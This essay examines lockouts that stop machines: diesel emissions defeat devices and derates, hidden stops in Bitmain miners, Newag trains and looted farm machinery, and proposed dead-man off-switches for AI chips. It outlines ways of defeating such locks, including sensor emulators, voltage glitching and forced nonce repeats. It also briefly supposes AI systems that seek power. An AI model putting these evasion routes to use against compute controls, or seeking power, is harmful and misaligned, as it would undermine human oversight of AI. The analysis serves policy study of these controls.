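The engine maker Cummins agreed to a $1.7 billion settlement in 2024 after the government accused it of building defeat devices into engines for Ram pickups. Jacobs (2026) points out in *Feds Won't Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* that these penalties were civil, so the same conduct would still be costly today.

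A manufacturer that cheats can undermine the emissions controls on every vehicle it sells without the buyers' knowledge. But once investigators catch it, they can obtain fines and repairs from a single company with a great deal to lose. Deletes involve dozens of software developers, many more shops, and owners who chose the modification and want to keep it. The Drive estimates that deleted pickups have also emitted ten times as much excess NOx as Volkswagen's American cars.

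### How the EPA counted deleted trucks

EPA based its 2020 estimate mainly on sellers' sales figures for delete tunes, which it obtained over about five years of civil investigations. Its engineers counted one deleted truck for every tune sold, a reasonable assumption because sellers restricted each tune to one vehicle at a time. They included only large pickups, with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds, and only full deletes, in which the owner removes or disables all the emissions hardware.

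The records confirmed 352,109 deleted trucks from 2009 to 2019. Many of the figures came from distributors that had each sold only part of a product's total, so the engineers assumed that a distributor's share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on how many others offered the same product. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and they assumed a 50 per cent share, they counted 2,000 trucks. This raised the estimate to 557,478, usually rounded to 550,000, so more than a third of it depends on assumed market shares.

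The higher figure equals 15 per cent of the 3.8 million diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later registered in 2016, and the confirmed figure 9 per cent. Both shares are approximate, because the engineers compared eleven years of deletes with one year's registrations. Some owners had scrapped their deleted trucks by 2016, and others had not yet bought theirs.

The real number of deletes in this period was probably higher. EPA had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it had identified, and it left out owners who changed the software but kept the hardware. EPA also warned against reading the figure as a national rate of tampering. DieselNet described the report as apparently the first attempt anywhere to quantify tampering with vehicle emissions systems. Even with these gaps, the report is much better evidence of the share of machines affected than any source on PlayStation modchips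 or copied tractor software.

The excess pollution depends on how clean the truck was to begin with:

| Controls originally fitted | Model years | Deleted trucks | Lifetime excess NOx (tons) | Tons per truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculation and a basic catalyst | 2003–2006 | 72,904 | 16,770 | 0.23 |
| The same plus a particulate filter | 2008–2010 | 129,555 | 65,114 | 0.50 |
| The same plus a catalyst that stores NOx | 2007–2012 | 150,954 | 159,001 | 1.05 |
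| Recirculation, filter and fluid-fed catalyst | 2010 onwards | 204,066 | 329,539 | 1.61 |
| All deleted trucks | | 557,478 | 570,423 | 1.02 |

The rows add up to one more than the totals because of rounding. Trucks with a fluid-fed catalyst made up 37 per cent of the deletes but will cause 58 per cent of the excess NOx, because they emit so little NOx when intact that removing the controls increases their emissions greatly. EPA calculates that it would take more than 9 million additional intact trucks to pollute as much as the deleted ones. The deleted trucks will also release about 5,000 tons of extra soot.

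### European trucks

Roadside inspections check vehicles in use, whereas EPA's method relies on sales. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency searched 3,735 trucks at five sites between August and November 2017 and found emissions cheat devices on 293 of them, or about 8 per cent. This rate is hard to compare with EPA's 15 per cent because the British inspectors checked commercial trucks, whose owners have different motives from American pickup owners. If the inspectors chose trucks that looked suspicious, 8 per cent would also overstate the rate among all trucks.

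European operators often use an emulator, a small box that sends the engine computer the signals it would get from a working catalyst and a full fluid tank. This is evasion, because the software keeps checking but receives false readings.

Researchers at Heidelberg University developed a way to look for such trucks without stopping them. They drove behind a truck and compared the NOx in its exhaust plume with the carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel the engine was burning. An emulator cannot hide the NOx because it changes only the signals inside the truck. But a high reading can also come from a broken part or a catalyst that has not warmed up, so it justifies an inspection but does not prove tampering.

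### Penalties beside the scale of tampering

The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. In that time it concluded 189 cases with more than $61 million in penalties, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The 172 civil cases ended in $55.5 million in penalties, and the 17 criminal cases ended in $5.6 million and a combined 54 months in prison.

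The $61 million in penalties works out to about $111 for each of the 550,000 trucks. This is only an illustration, because the trucks were deleted before 2020 and the cases also covered other kinds of vehicle. In 2020 the law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each defeat device. The maximum for 550,000 devices would have been $2.65 billion, more than 40 times what the agency obtained.

Owners had even less to fear from federal enforcement. In a letter accompanying the 2020 report, Evan Belser, then deputy director of EPA's air enforcement division, wrote that federal cases generally focused on manufacturers and suppliers. He hoped states would reduce demand by enforcing their own laws against tampered vehicles. An owner could face a federal penalty of up to $4,819, but if the agency almost never pursued individuals, the expected penalty was close to zero.

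Going after suppliers was a sensible use of a small staff. Belser wrote that over a few years the agency had resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million devices, or about 14,000 per case. Even so, *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, The Day's article on the study, reported that many retailers advertised the devices openly online and often avoided penalties, partly because agencies lacked resources. No later count of deleted pickups appears to exist, so it is unclear how much the 189 cases reduced sales.

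For a seller like the one in Reichley's article, prison was a far more serious penalty than a fine. The business took in $4.3 million over two years, which would be about 950 trucks if it charged its highest price for each. The owner was fined $25,000, less than 1 per cent of that revenue, and sentenced to four months in prison.

### A safety interlock that trips too often

A derate resembles a safety interlock, a device that stops a machine when a condition for safe operation is missing. A microwave oven, for example, shuts off when someone opens the door. People tolerate an interlock that trips for good reason, but if it often stops a machine that is working properly, they look for a way to disable it. False alarms also led the smartcard makers to give up their clock alarm, but a false trip harms a trucker much more. The truck may need a tow, the load arrives late, and the driver may be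 driving slowly on a fast road.

Faulty sensors caused at least some of the derates. In February 2026 the EPA demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers that account for over 80 per cent of the products used in exhaust-fluid systems. CDLLife's *EPA removes DEF sensor requirement in move to save truckers and farmers* (2026) quotes the agency's preliminary finding that sensor failures were "a significant source of warranty claims" and of derates related to exhaust fluid. The agency did not say what share of derates faulty sensors caused.

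Even a fairly reliable sensor can produce mostly false trips if few operators misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 trucks, 10 run without fluid in a given year and 30 others have a sensor failure. If all 40 derate, three-quarters of the derates are false. Reducing the sensor failures to 10 would still leave half of them false. Drivers in the first case would be right to regard most derates as a nuisance, but they would not see how many other drivers bought fluid only to avoid one. Warranty claims cannot measure this deterrence either, because much of it occurs on trucks that never derate.

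### What motivated the deletes

The fluid is too cheap to explain many deletes on pickups. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which the environmental organisation submitted with seven other groups, prices the fluid at $3.50 a gallon, enough for about 50 gallons of diesel. That adds seven cents to the cost of each gallon of diesel. A pickup that burns 1,000 gallons a year would need $70 of fluid, so the owner would take more than 60 years to recover the cost of a $4,500 delete through savings on fluid alone. A long-haul truck that burns 15,000 gallons a year would need $1,050 of fluid, so its owner would recover the same cost in a little over four years.

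A false trip can cost a trucker more than the fluid. If a long-haul operator also loses $2,500 to a derate every second year, the delete pays for itself in about two years, compared with three and a half years if the operator has only one such breakdown in ten years. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable averages for these costs.

EPA's 2020 report lists the cost and time of maintenance first among owners' reasons, then fuel economy, power and customisation, but does not estimate how common each reason is. Jacobs writes that owners blame the filter and the recirculation system for poor reliability, lost performance and worse fuel economy. A single delete can address all of these complaints, so even a survey that owners answered honestly might not show which one motivated them.

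In the table of deleted trucks, about 63 per cent came from groups without a fluid-fed catalyst, so a bad exhaust-fluid sensor could not have stopped them. Fluid-related derates can therefore have prompted at most 37 per cent of the deletes, and the real share must be smaller because some owners of those trucks wanted power or better mileage. Other faults, such as a clogged filter, can also cut an engine's power, so false trips remain possible on the older trucks.

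About half of the owners deleted the controls by the time their truck was three years old. Many trucks of that age are still under warranty, and a delete puts the warranty at risk, so these owners were probably not motivated mainly by repair bills. They may have wanted more power, or to avoid losing working days, which a warranty does not usually cover. The ages are rough because the engineers estimated them from the average model year of each group of trucks.

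Cold weather, which freezes exhaust fluid, does not explain where deletes were common. North Dakota had the highest estimated rate, at 25.6 per cent of pickups from 2003 or later, but Kentucky's rate was 21.8 per cent and Alaska's only 18 per cent. This evidence suggests that most pickup deletes had causes other than false trips, although false trips gave some owners a strong reason to delete and gave the whole trade a sympathetic argument. False trips may well have played a larger part in deletes on heavy commercial trucks, where a lost day is more expensive.

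### Softer derates

The EPA had acknowledged the problem before the second Trump administration. Its 2023 rule for new heavy-duty engines weakened the lock slightly by giving drivers more warning before a derate. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency expected this to limit frustration and make operators less likely to disable the controls completely.

On 12 August 2025 the agency went further. It issued guidance urging manufacturers to change the software in existing vehicles to give drivers more time to repair a fault before a severe loss of power, according to Overdrive's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks* (2025). Trucks from model year 2027 would have to avoid a sudden loss of power even after they ran out of fluid. The derate remained, but it came later and was less drastic.

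In February 2026 the EPA told manufacturers that they could not use the Clean Air Act to justify withholding repair tools, including those for restarting farm machines after an emissions shutdown. On 27 March it allowed them to remove the sensor that tests the quality of diesel exhaust fluid and rely on NOx sensors. This was arguably the best of the changes, because it addressed false trips while keeping the lock. NOx sensors measure the pollution that the rule exists to prevent, whereas a fluid sensor can stop a truck whose exhaust is clean. NOx sensors can fail too, but the truck would no longer need both kinds to work.

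### Pardons and the end of criminal cases

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act by disabling emissions controls. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had asked for the pardon and called the case a "weaponized" prosecution by the Biden administration. CBS News noted that she offered no evidence. The EPA had already begun to focus on aftermarket defeat devices during Trump's first term.

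On 21 January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with emissions software and to drop those already pending. CBS News, which saw the memo, reported that it could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. Some of the indictments dated from 2025, after Trump returned to office.

The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device that the law requires someone to maintain. Lawyers for Tracy Coiteux, a shop owner appealing her conviction, argued that a truck's diagnostic system is not "required to be maintained", so tampering with it could only be a civil violation. The opposing argument, made in an internal EPA memo, was that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when they left the factory. The appeals court had not yet ruled when Blanche issued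 his order. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the Justice Department, described the order as essentially a confession of error in a case the department had won at trial.

Deletes remained illegal after the order, and civil penalties still applied. Jacobs noted that the department had said nothing about relaxing enforcement against the removal of filters or other hardware. SEMA, a trade body for makers of car accessories, welcomed the end of "overly harsh penalties" but stressed that federal law still prohibited tampering. National Law Review added that prosecutors could still bring charges under other statutes, such as those against smuggling, and that a later administration could prosecute offences up to five years old.

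Only 9 per cent of the concluded cases from 2020 to 2023 were criminal, so the order affected a small share of EPA's enforcement cases. It probably had a larger effect on deterrence, because a seller can raise prices to cover a civil penalty but cannot avoid a prison sentence that way. In July 2026 Trump pardoned nine more people convicted of such offences, including the owner of the $4.3 million business, and a future government cannot reverse those pardons as it could an enforcement policy.

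Civil enforcement has weakened as well, though less clearly. In a memorandum of 29 June 2026, the president told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026). This wording does not protect someone who permanently removes a working filter. But an owner who disables the controls and claims to be waiting for a part may be hard to distinguish from one who is really making a repair.

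### The proposal to remove derates

On 9 July 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the derate requirement. New trucks and farm machines would show a continuous warning and sound an alarm for 90 seconds at set intervals, but would no longer be required to lose power. According to Van Ness Feldman, manufacturers could keep the existing derates through model year 2028. The agency was also considering guidance that would let manufacturers remove derates from vehicles already in use, which far outnumber new ones.

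The proposal would keep the check but remove the component that acts on it. Owners would not need to develop or buy anything to run without fluid, and would only have to put up with the alarm. Because this lock exists only by regulation, a change of government can end it. Any shutdown rule for AI chips carries the same risk.

EPA's fact sheet *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) argues that the proposal would end sudden speed losses and shutdowns caused by failures in the diesel exhaust fluid system. CCJ's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements* quotes Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, as saying that the reform "restores equipment reliability". This is a reasonable case for an operator whose truck has stopped because of a bad sensor, since the truck was not polluting and the driver could not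 have repaired it at the roadside.

The savings the EPA advertised do not strengthen that case. The agency estimated up to $12 billion in total and up to $6,000 per new truck, but these savings come from keeping the shorter emissions warranties of 2026 instead of the longer ones due in 2027. Van Ness Feldman notes that the EPA expected higher operating costs to offset much of the savings. Earlier administrations had lengthened the warranties partly to discourage tampering, since owners who get free repairs have less reason to delete their emissions controls. The proposal would therefore remove false trips as a cause of tampering, but it would also give owners more reason to tamper to avoid repair bills.

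### Estimates of the harm

The fact sheet predicts that the revised rule would retain almost 90 per cent of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule. NRDC and the other groups objected that the EPA had made no attempt to measure how much emissions would rise without derates. Their comments of 28 August 2026 contain estimates for three shares of heavy road vehicles running without fluid between 2027 and 2055. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across two assumptions about how much NOx an untreated engine emits:

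| Share running without fluid | Extra NOx (million tons) | Increase over expected NOx | Premature deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4–4.3 | 21–38% | 16,200–37,300 |
| 10% | 12.2–21.4 | 108–189% | 81,000–186,500 |
| 20% | 23.8–42.0 | 211–372% | 156,000–347,000 |

The groups did not estimate which share is most likely. The harm rises almost in proportion to the share, so the range in deaths, from 16,200 to 347,000, mostly reflects uncertainty about what truckers would do. The calculation shows that even a small minority could have a very large effect, because a truck without fluid can emit as much as 100 times the NOx. Total emissions would double if between 5 and 9 per cent of vehicles ran without fluid.

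The EPA's 15 per cent for pickups is only weak support for the higher estimates. Those owners paid for a delete and risked a penalty, but many of them wanted power or better mileage, and leaving the fluid tank empty provides neither. Long-haul operators could save more on fluid but would also lose more if the engine were damaged. Jacqueline Gelb, president of the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association, told Congress that removing the fluid entirely could cause catastrophic equipment failures. Van Ness Feldman expects that some manufacturers may keep a derate to protect the hardware, which would affect drivers in much the same way as the one the EPA wants to drop.

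State inspections would be another obstacle. The Clean Air Act lets states regulate vehicles already in use, and Van Ness Feldman expects inspection programmes to make drivers deal with a warning before they can renew a registration. But many trucks never face such an inspection, and a tune that silences the alarm would presumably be easier to write than a full delete. The 2 per cent scenario therefore seems plausible. The 20 per cent scenario would probably require manufacturers to remove derates from existing trucks and most states to do nothing about it.

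The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) argued that replacing derates with temporary alerts would make compliance with the NOx controls effectively voluntary. In comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), a coalition of states and cities also opposed the proposal, saying it would increase emissions of smog-forming and toxic pollutants.

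The EPA had not issued a final rule by late November 2026. Truck fleets were still waiting for one on 16 November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). On 24 November, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) described the rules as "down-to-the-wire". Some customers had put off orders because they did not know what the new engines would cost, according to FleetOwner's *Despite order delays, Daimler plans no significant Q1 downshift* (2026). Until the agency finishes the rule, its regulations require derates on new trucks with fluid-fed catalysts.

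## Machines that stop on a manufacturer's command or schedule

Locks that stop the whole machine are rarer than locks that limit it. A truck in the last stage of a derate can still drive slowly to a garage, and a graphics card with Nvidia's limiter still ran every game. Three cases of complete lockout became public between 2017 and 2023, and they are the closest precedents for a mechanism that would shut down an AI chip. Bitcoin mining machines contained code that would have let their manufacturer switch them off over the internet. Polish trains would not start after standing in a workshop run by their manufacturer's competitor. A remote lock kept Russian troops from using farm machinery they had taken from a Ukrainian dealer.

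### The shut-off code in Bitmain's mining machines

Bitmain, a Chinese manufacturer, dominated the market for Bitcoin-mining machines. These machines do much the same work as the graphics cards that mined Ethereum, but use chips built only for mining. On 26 April 2017, a website called Antbleed went online and revealed a shut-off function in the firmware of Bitmain's Antminer machines.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else’s)* explained how the remote shutdown worked. Every one to eleven minutes, an Antminer tried to contact a server at an internet address that Bitmain owned. If it connected, it sent its serial number and network addresses, and the server could reply "true" or "false". If the reply was "false", the machine stopped mining. The serial number would have let Bitmain single out one customer.

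When the code became public, no server was running at that address, and machines that received no reply kept mining. The function was therefore a kill signal, which works only if it arrives, whereas a dead-man switch would have stopped the machines once the replies ceased. The machines also did not use a secret key to verify where a reply came from, so an internet provider, a government or a hacker who could redirect the address could have stopped them.

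Nobody knows how many machines were affected. Bitcoin Magazine's anonymous source guessed that they supplied at least half of the Bitcoin network's computing power, but CoinDesk's *Antbleed* found no clear data. A Canadian miner quoted in crypto.news' *Feature, Bug or Backdoor?* imitated Bitmain's server on his own network, and 12 per cent of his machines stopped. These were most, but not all, of his machines made since Bitmain added the code, and he could not explain why the rest kept running.

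Owners could disable the function without hiring anyone, because whoever disclosed it also published a one-line fix that kept the machine from reaching Bitmain's address. Bitmain released firmware without the code almost immediately, according to CoinDesk. Each owner still had to update their machines by hand, as Brave New Coin pointed out, and no figures show how many did. Bitmain had added the function to its published source code on 12 July 2016, and anyone could have read it there for 288 days before someone raised the alarm.

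Bitmain gave its explanation in *Antminer Firmware Update* (2017). Many owners keep their machines in buildings run by other companies, and some of those companies had refused to return them, keeping about 1,000 machines in China in 2014 and about 2,000 in Georgia in 2015. Bitmain had also lost machines of its own in Canada. It wanted owners to be able to shut down stolen machines, but ran into technical problems. It closed its test server in December 2016 and left the unfinished code in the firmware by mistake. It apologised and promised that any later version would be off by default and would work with a server the customer controlled.

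The thefts make this explanation believable. Guy Corem, who had run a competing manufacturer, told CoinDesk that the feature made sense and blamed the leftover code on incompetence and negligence. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd suspected that Bitmain might have wanted a last resort against competitors, but he belonged to a group of developers whose plans for Bitcoin the company opposed. The feature was a poor defence against theft, because a dishonest host could have disabled it with the same one-line fix available to owners. Jihan Wu, Bitmain's chief executive, conceded to crypto.news that this made it worthless in its current state. There is no sign that Bitmain ever used it.

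### The trains that would not leave the workshop

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, received 11 Impuls trains from the manufacturer Newag in 2017. They needed a major service after a million kilometres, according to Titterington's *Hacking a train* (2024). Newag bid for the work in 2021, but the railway chose an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), and allowed it about three months per train. According to a chronology in Newag's position statement, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), SPS had still not got the trains running seven months after signing the contract.

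The rail news site RAILTARGET describes two trains standing in the workshops. When SPS coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its Impuls trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that was not in the 20,000 pages of documentation.

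BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes the mechanics' problem: "the train was fine, it just wouldn't run". SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zloty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists. Three of its members got the trains running in 2022 after analysing the software for two months, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The public learned of their work in December 2023.

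Dragon Sector concluded that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to lock up. In *Newag admits*, Woźniak describes various conditions that triggered the locks. One was standing still for more than 21 days, as a train might during a long service. Another was a GPS position inside areas that matched the sites of independent workshops. Train 31WE-015, a different Impuls model, locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December, and unlocked on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

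None of these conditions needed an outside command, so cutting the train's communications would not have cleared a lock triggered by the date or by standing still. But everything that determined whether the train would run was stored on board, and Dragon Sector freed most of the trains by changing values in the memory that held the controller's settings. The group did not modify the software, because the railway would have needed a new certificate to run modified software on public track. It therefore did not fix 31WE-015, whose lock depended only on the date.

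Newag denies ever building anything into its trains that would cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and that unreliable trains would hurt its sales. It says SPS took on work for which it had neither the software nor a licence, and then hired hackers instead of buying what it lacked. But it concedes that the hackers got the trains running. According to the technology news site 404 Media, Newag also demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains as unsafe, but could not substantiate that claim.

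In December 2023 Newag suggested that its competitors might have tampered with the software. This is hard to reconcile with its own chronology, in which two trains developed faults in June 2022, before the railway had sent them for service. Newag also states in its copyright suit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Woźniak reports that Poland's computer emergency response team found the group's conclusions trustworthy. However, Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls* reports that an audit commissioned by Newag found no blocking mechanism. The audit could settle the question only if it covered the software on the trains in 2022.

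Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. It is claiming more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Neither court had ruled when Spider's Web published *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* in March 2026.

Part of the Warsaw case depends on what counts as a repair. The European Union's Court of Justice has held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a stored value does not correct an error, and that neither the railway nor SPS had a licence. Because Dragon Sector left the software unchanged, the trains could still run legally, but this also allowed Newag to make the first of these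 arguments.

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the locking code, when it was installed on the trains, or how many trains in other fleets contain it.

### The farm machinery from Melitopol

Russian forces captured Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, in March 2022. They took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer, and moved them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. Most accounts go back to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, which relied on a Ukrainian businessman in the area. He said the troops could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely.

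There is other evidence for the lock besides his account. Agrotek wrote about the thefts on Facebook, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen machinery, commented there that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer with locking them, while other outlets credit Deere. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reports that only some of the 27 machines were disabled.

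Much less is known about attempts to undo the lock. LADbible (2022) relayed a claim by CNN's source that the troops were trying to crack it, and King (2022) quoted the source as saying the machines were gathering dust on a farm near Grozny. Neither report identifies a hired expert, describes a method or gives a result. At most, they show that the lock had held for some weeks by early May 2022.

Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) doubted that the looters would find help, because the best-known hackers of such equipment were Ukrainian. But in 2017, American farmers were buying copied Deere software from Poland as well as Ukraine, so the looters might have found a seller outside Ukraine. It is unknown whether any of those copies could release a remote lock. The looters could also have stripped the machines and sold the parts.

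### What each operator could spend and whom they still needed

| | Antminers | Impuls trains | Melitopol machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reply from Bitmain's server | Standing still, location or date | A remote command |
| Did the operator know of it? | Not before April 2017, in most cases | No | Probably not |
| Machines | Unknown, perhaps half of the network's capacity | 11 at one railway, more elsewhere | Up to 27 |
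| Who wanted to undo it | Owners with anything from one machine to a whole farm | A railway and its workshop | Troops with military transport |
| Help | A free fix | Three specialists | Not known |
| Time to undo | Fix available at once | Two months of analysis | No result reported |

Nvidia's limiter was worth defeating only because many miners would benefit, but the trains and farm machinery were so valuable that unlocking a handful could justify hiring experts. If SPS's penalty was 5,000 zloty a day, another two months of delay would have cost it 300,000 zloty. If the Melitopol looters could have sold the parts for 40 per cent of the machinery's value, unlocking it would have earned them up to $3 million more, or about $111,000 per machine.

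The threat of a lawsuit would have meant little to the soldiers who were already stealing the machines, but SPS had more to fear from the law. Newag's two claims total 11.5 million zloty, 38 times those two months of penalties, so even a 3 per cent chance of having to pay in full would have outweighed the saving. The threat could therefore have protected the trains better than the software did, but probably only if SPS had known of the lock in advance and expected to be sued.

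The three groups also differed in how much they would need the manufacturer later. A miner could keep an Antminer running with little more than an occasional firmware update. Koleje Dolnośląskie depended on Newag even while its contractor was working around the lock. According to Newag's chronology, the railway ordered diagnoses from the company for five of its 11 trains in 2022. When Woźniak asked how Newag's technicians had unlocked trains, the company replied only that they had restored the "integrity of these systems". The looters would also have needed parts and software, but they probably could not have asked Agrotek for them.

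### Why hidden and declared stops fail differently

A hidden stop delays the operator by making them look for the wrong fault. SPS's mechanics could have replaced every part of a train without finding anything broken. The delay ends once someone knows where to look, and both hidden stops then took little work to defeat. The Antminers needed one line, and most of the trains needed changes to a few stored values. Secrecy may have kept the mechanisms weak. A train that needed a new signed permission from Newag every week would have been much harder to unlock, but the railway would have noticed the requests.

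Using a hidden stop also reveals it. One train that will not start looks like a breakdown, but several that stop in different workshops give the operator a reason to pay for an investigation. The controller may get only one effective use of the stop against a capable operator, though that might be enough if the whole fleet needs to be stopped only once.

Once a lock is exposed, the manufacturer is poorly placed to repair or defend it. Bitmain apologised and removed its code. Newag can't openly strengthen a mechanism that it says never existed, or claim that its customers agreed to it, so it is suing over copyright and reputation instead.

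These cases probably make hidden stops look weaker than they are, because any that nobody has found are missing from the record.

When a manufacturer discloses that it can stop a machine, the operator can prepare by keeping the machine offline, paying for a way around the lock in advance or buying from another manufacturer. The lock therefore has to withstand people who know how it works. Deere's remote lock was a known feature, but the looters seem to have discovered it only after moving the machines to Chechnya. Its apparent success is therefore little evidence of how well it would work against thieves who expected it and cut off the signal first.

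In return, whoever controls a declared stop can put it in the contract, test it, repair it and send inspectors to look for interference. Newag recommended a similar measure to the Polish authorities, citing safety. It proposed seals on the connectors that technicians use to reach a train's control system. Such seals would reveal tampering, but an owner has little reason to accept them without knowing what they protect.

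A manufacturer that discloses a stop function can also lose sales, since few customers want a machine that someone else can switch off. Hiding the function risks suspicion that continues long after the manufacturer removes it. In November 2025, more than eight years after Bitmain removed its function, The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) reported that American officials had examined whether someone could use the company's machines for spying or to sabotage the power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control them remotely.

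## Shutdown mechanisms proposed for AI chips

No public evidence shows that any AI chip on sale contains a mandatory shutdown mechanism, and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, denies that its products have one. A hidden mechanism could still exist, since owners of Bitmain's mining machines overlooked the shut-off code in them for months. But buyers would know from the start about the mechanisms that researchers and lawmakers propose.

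The proposals concern AI accelerators, processors designed for the huge volume of arithmetic that AI systems require. Developers run thousands of them together in data centres. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers physical control of the data centres the simplest way to govern the chips' use. However, many chips end up in places with little oversight, where someone may steal them or use them without permission. Petrie also describes a more unusual case, in which a leading laboratory discovers that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A government might then urgently want to stop chips that it cannot reach.

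### Kill signals and dead-man switches

A kill signal commands a running machine to stop, so an operator can keep the machine running by preventing the signal from arriving. AI chips can work without the internet, so the operator can keep them on a private network inside a building that blocks radio signals. Petrie therefore sees no reliable way to switch off shielded, offline chips in unknown locations. Bitmain's shut-off function had the same weakness.

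A dead-man switch stops a chip unless a controller regularly renews its permission to run. Isolating the chip does not help the operator, because an isolated chip cannot receive the next permission. To keep it running, the operator must keep the controller's approval or defeat the lock.

The controller of a dead-man switch still has to know whose requests to refuse. A smuggler could relay a chip's requests through its original buyer, and the controller would approve them if it believed the chip had never moved. To prevent this, the controller needs an independent way to check where the chips are and who is using them.

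A chip that needs regular permission to keep working can also stop an innocent operator whose connection fails. If each permission lasts 30 days, an operator whom the controller cuts off can keep working for up to 30 days, or 15 on average if the decision comes at a random time. With one-day permissions, the average falls to half a day, but a two-day outage would shut down every customer it affected. Petrie suggests permissions that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as backups.

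### Thousands of small switches inside the chip

Petrie's own design puts thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout the accelerator. Each is a separate dead-man switch that controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data.

A block has a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip sends the nonce to an authorizer, probably through the owner. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with a private key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

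The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip to move it loses any remaining permission. But an honest operator whose data centre lost both its power and its connection could not restart it until new licences arrived, even if the old ones had not expired.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and two licences a day per block for five years, or about 36 trillion licences in total. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. But this holds only while the random number generator works properly, and an operator might try to disturb it until it repeats a nonce. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness, and would give some blocks a counter in permanent memory instead.

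The block does not need to store a secret, because it contains only the public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. The authorizer keeps the private key and must protect it. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA to sign licences, so an authorizer that reused a random number across signatures, as Sony did with the PlayStation 3, would expose its private key.

An operator without that key would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. If a disturbance of the chip's voltage had a 1 per cent chance of getting past each block, and the results were independent, the chance of getting past ten blocks at once would be 1 in 10²⁰. The chip has thousands of blocks. An attacker might try to defeat them one after another, so Petrie suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance. Rewiring the blocks would also be laborious, because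 each chip would need thousands of edits. Engineers can edit a finished chip with a focused beam of charged atoms, but the most common tools of this kind cannot resolve details as small as those on an advanced AI chip.

These obstacles raise the cost of defeating each chip, which owners who defeated the locks on consoles or graphics cards seldom had to worry about. They help much less against an error that all the blocks share. If the circuit that verifies signatures accepted a certain malformed licence, 10,000 copies of the circuit would accept it too. To address this, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, with different cryptography and physical layouts.

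One of these variants uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, after which the operator has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. On average, they would then have to guess 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence, which would take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. This probably overstates the time needed, because an operator who could keep requesting new selections might wait for one that mostly covered bits they already had.

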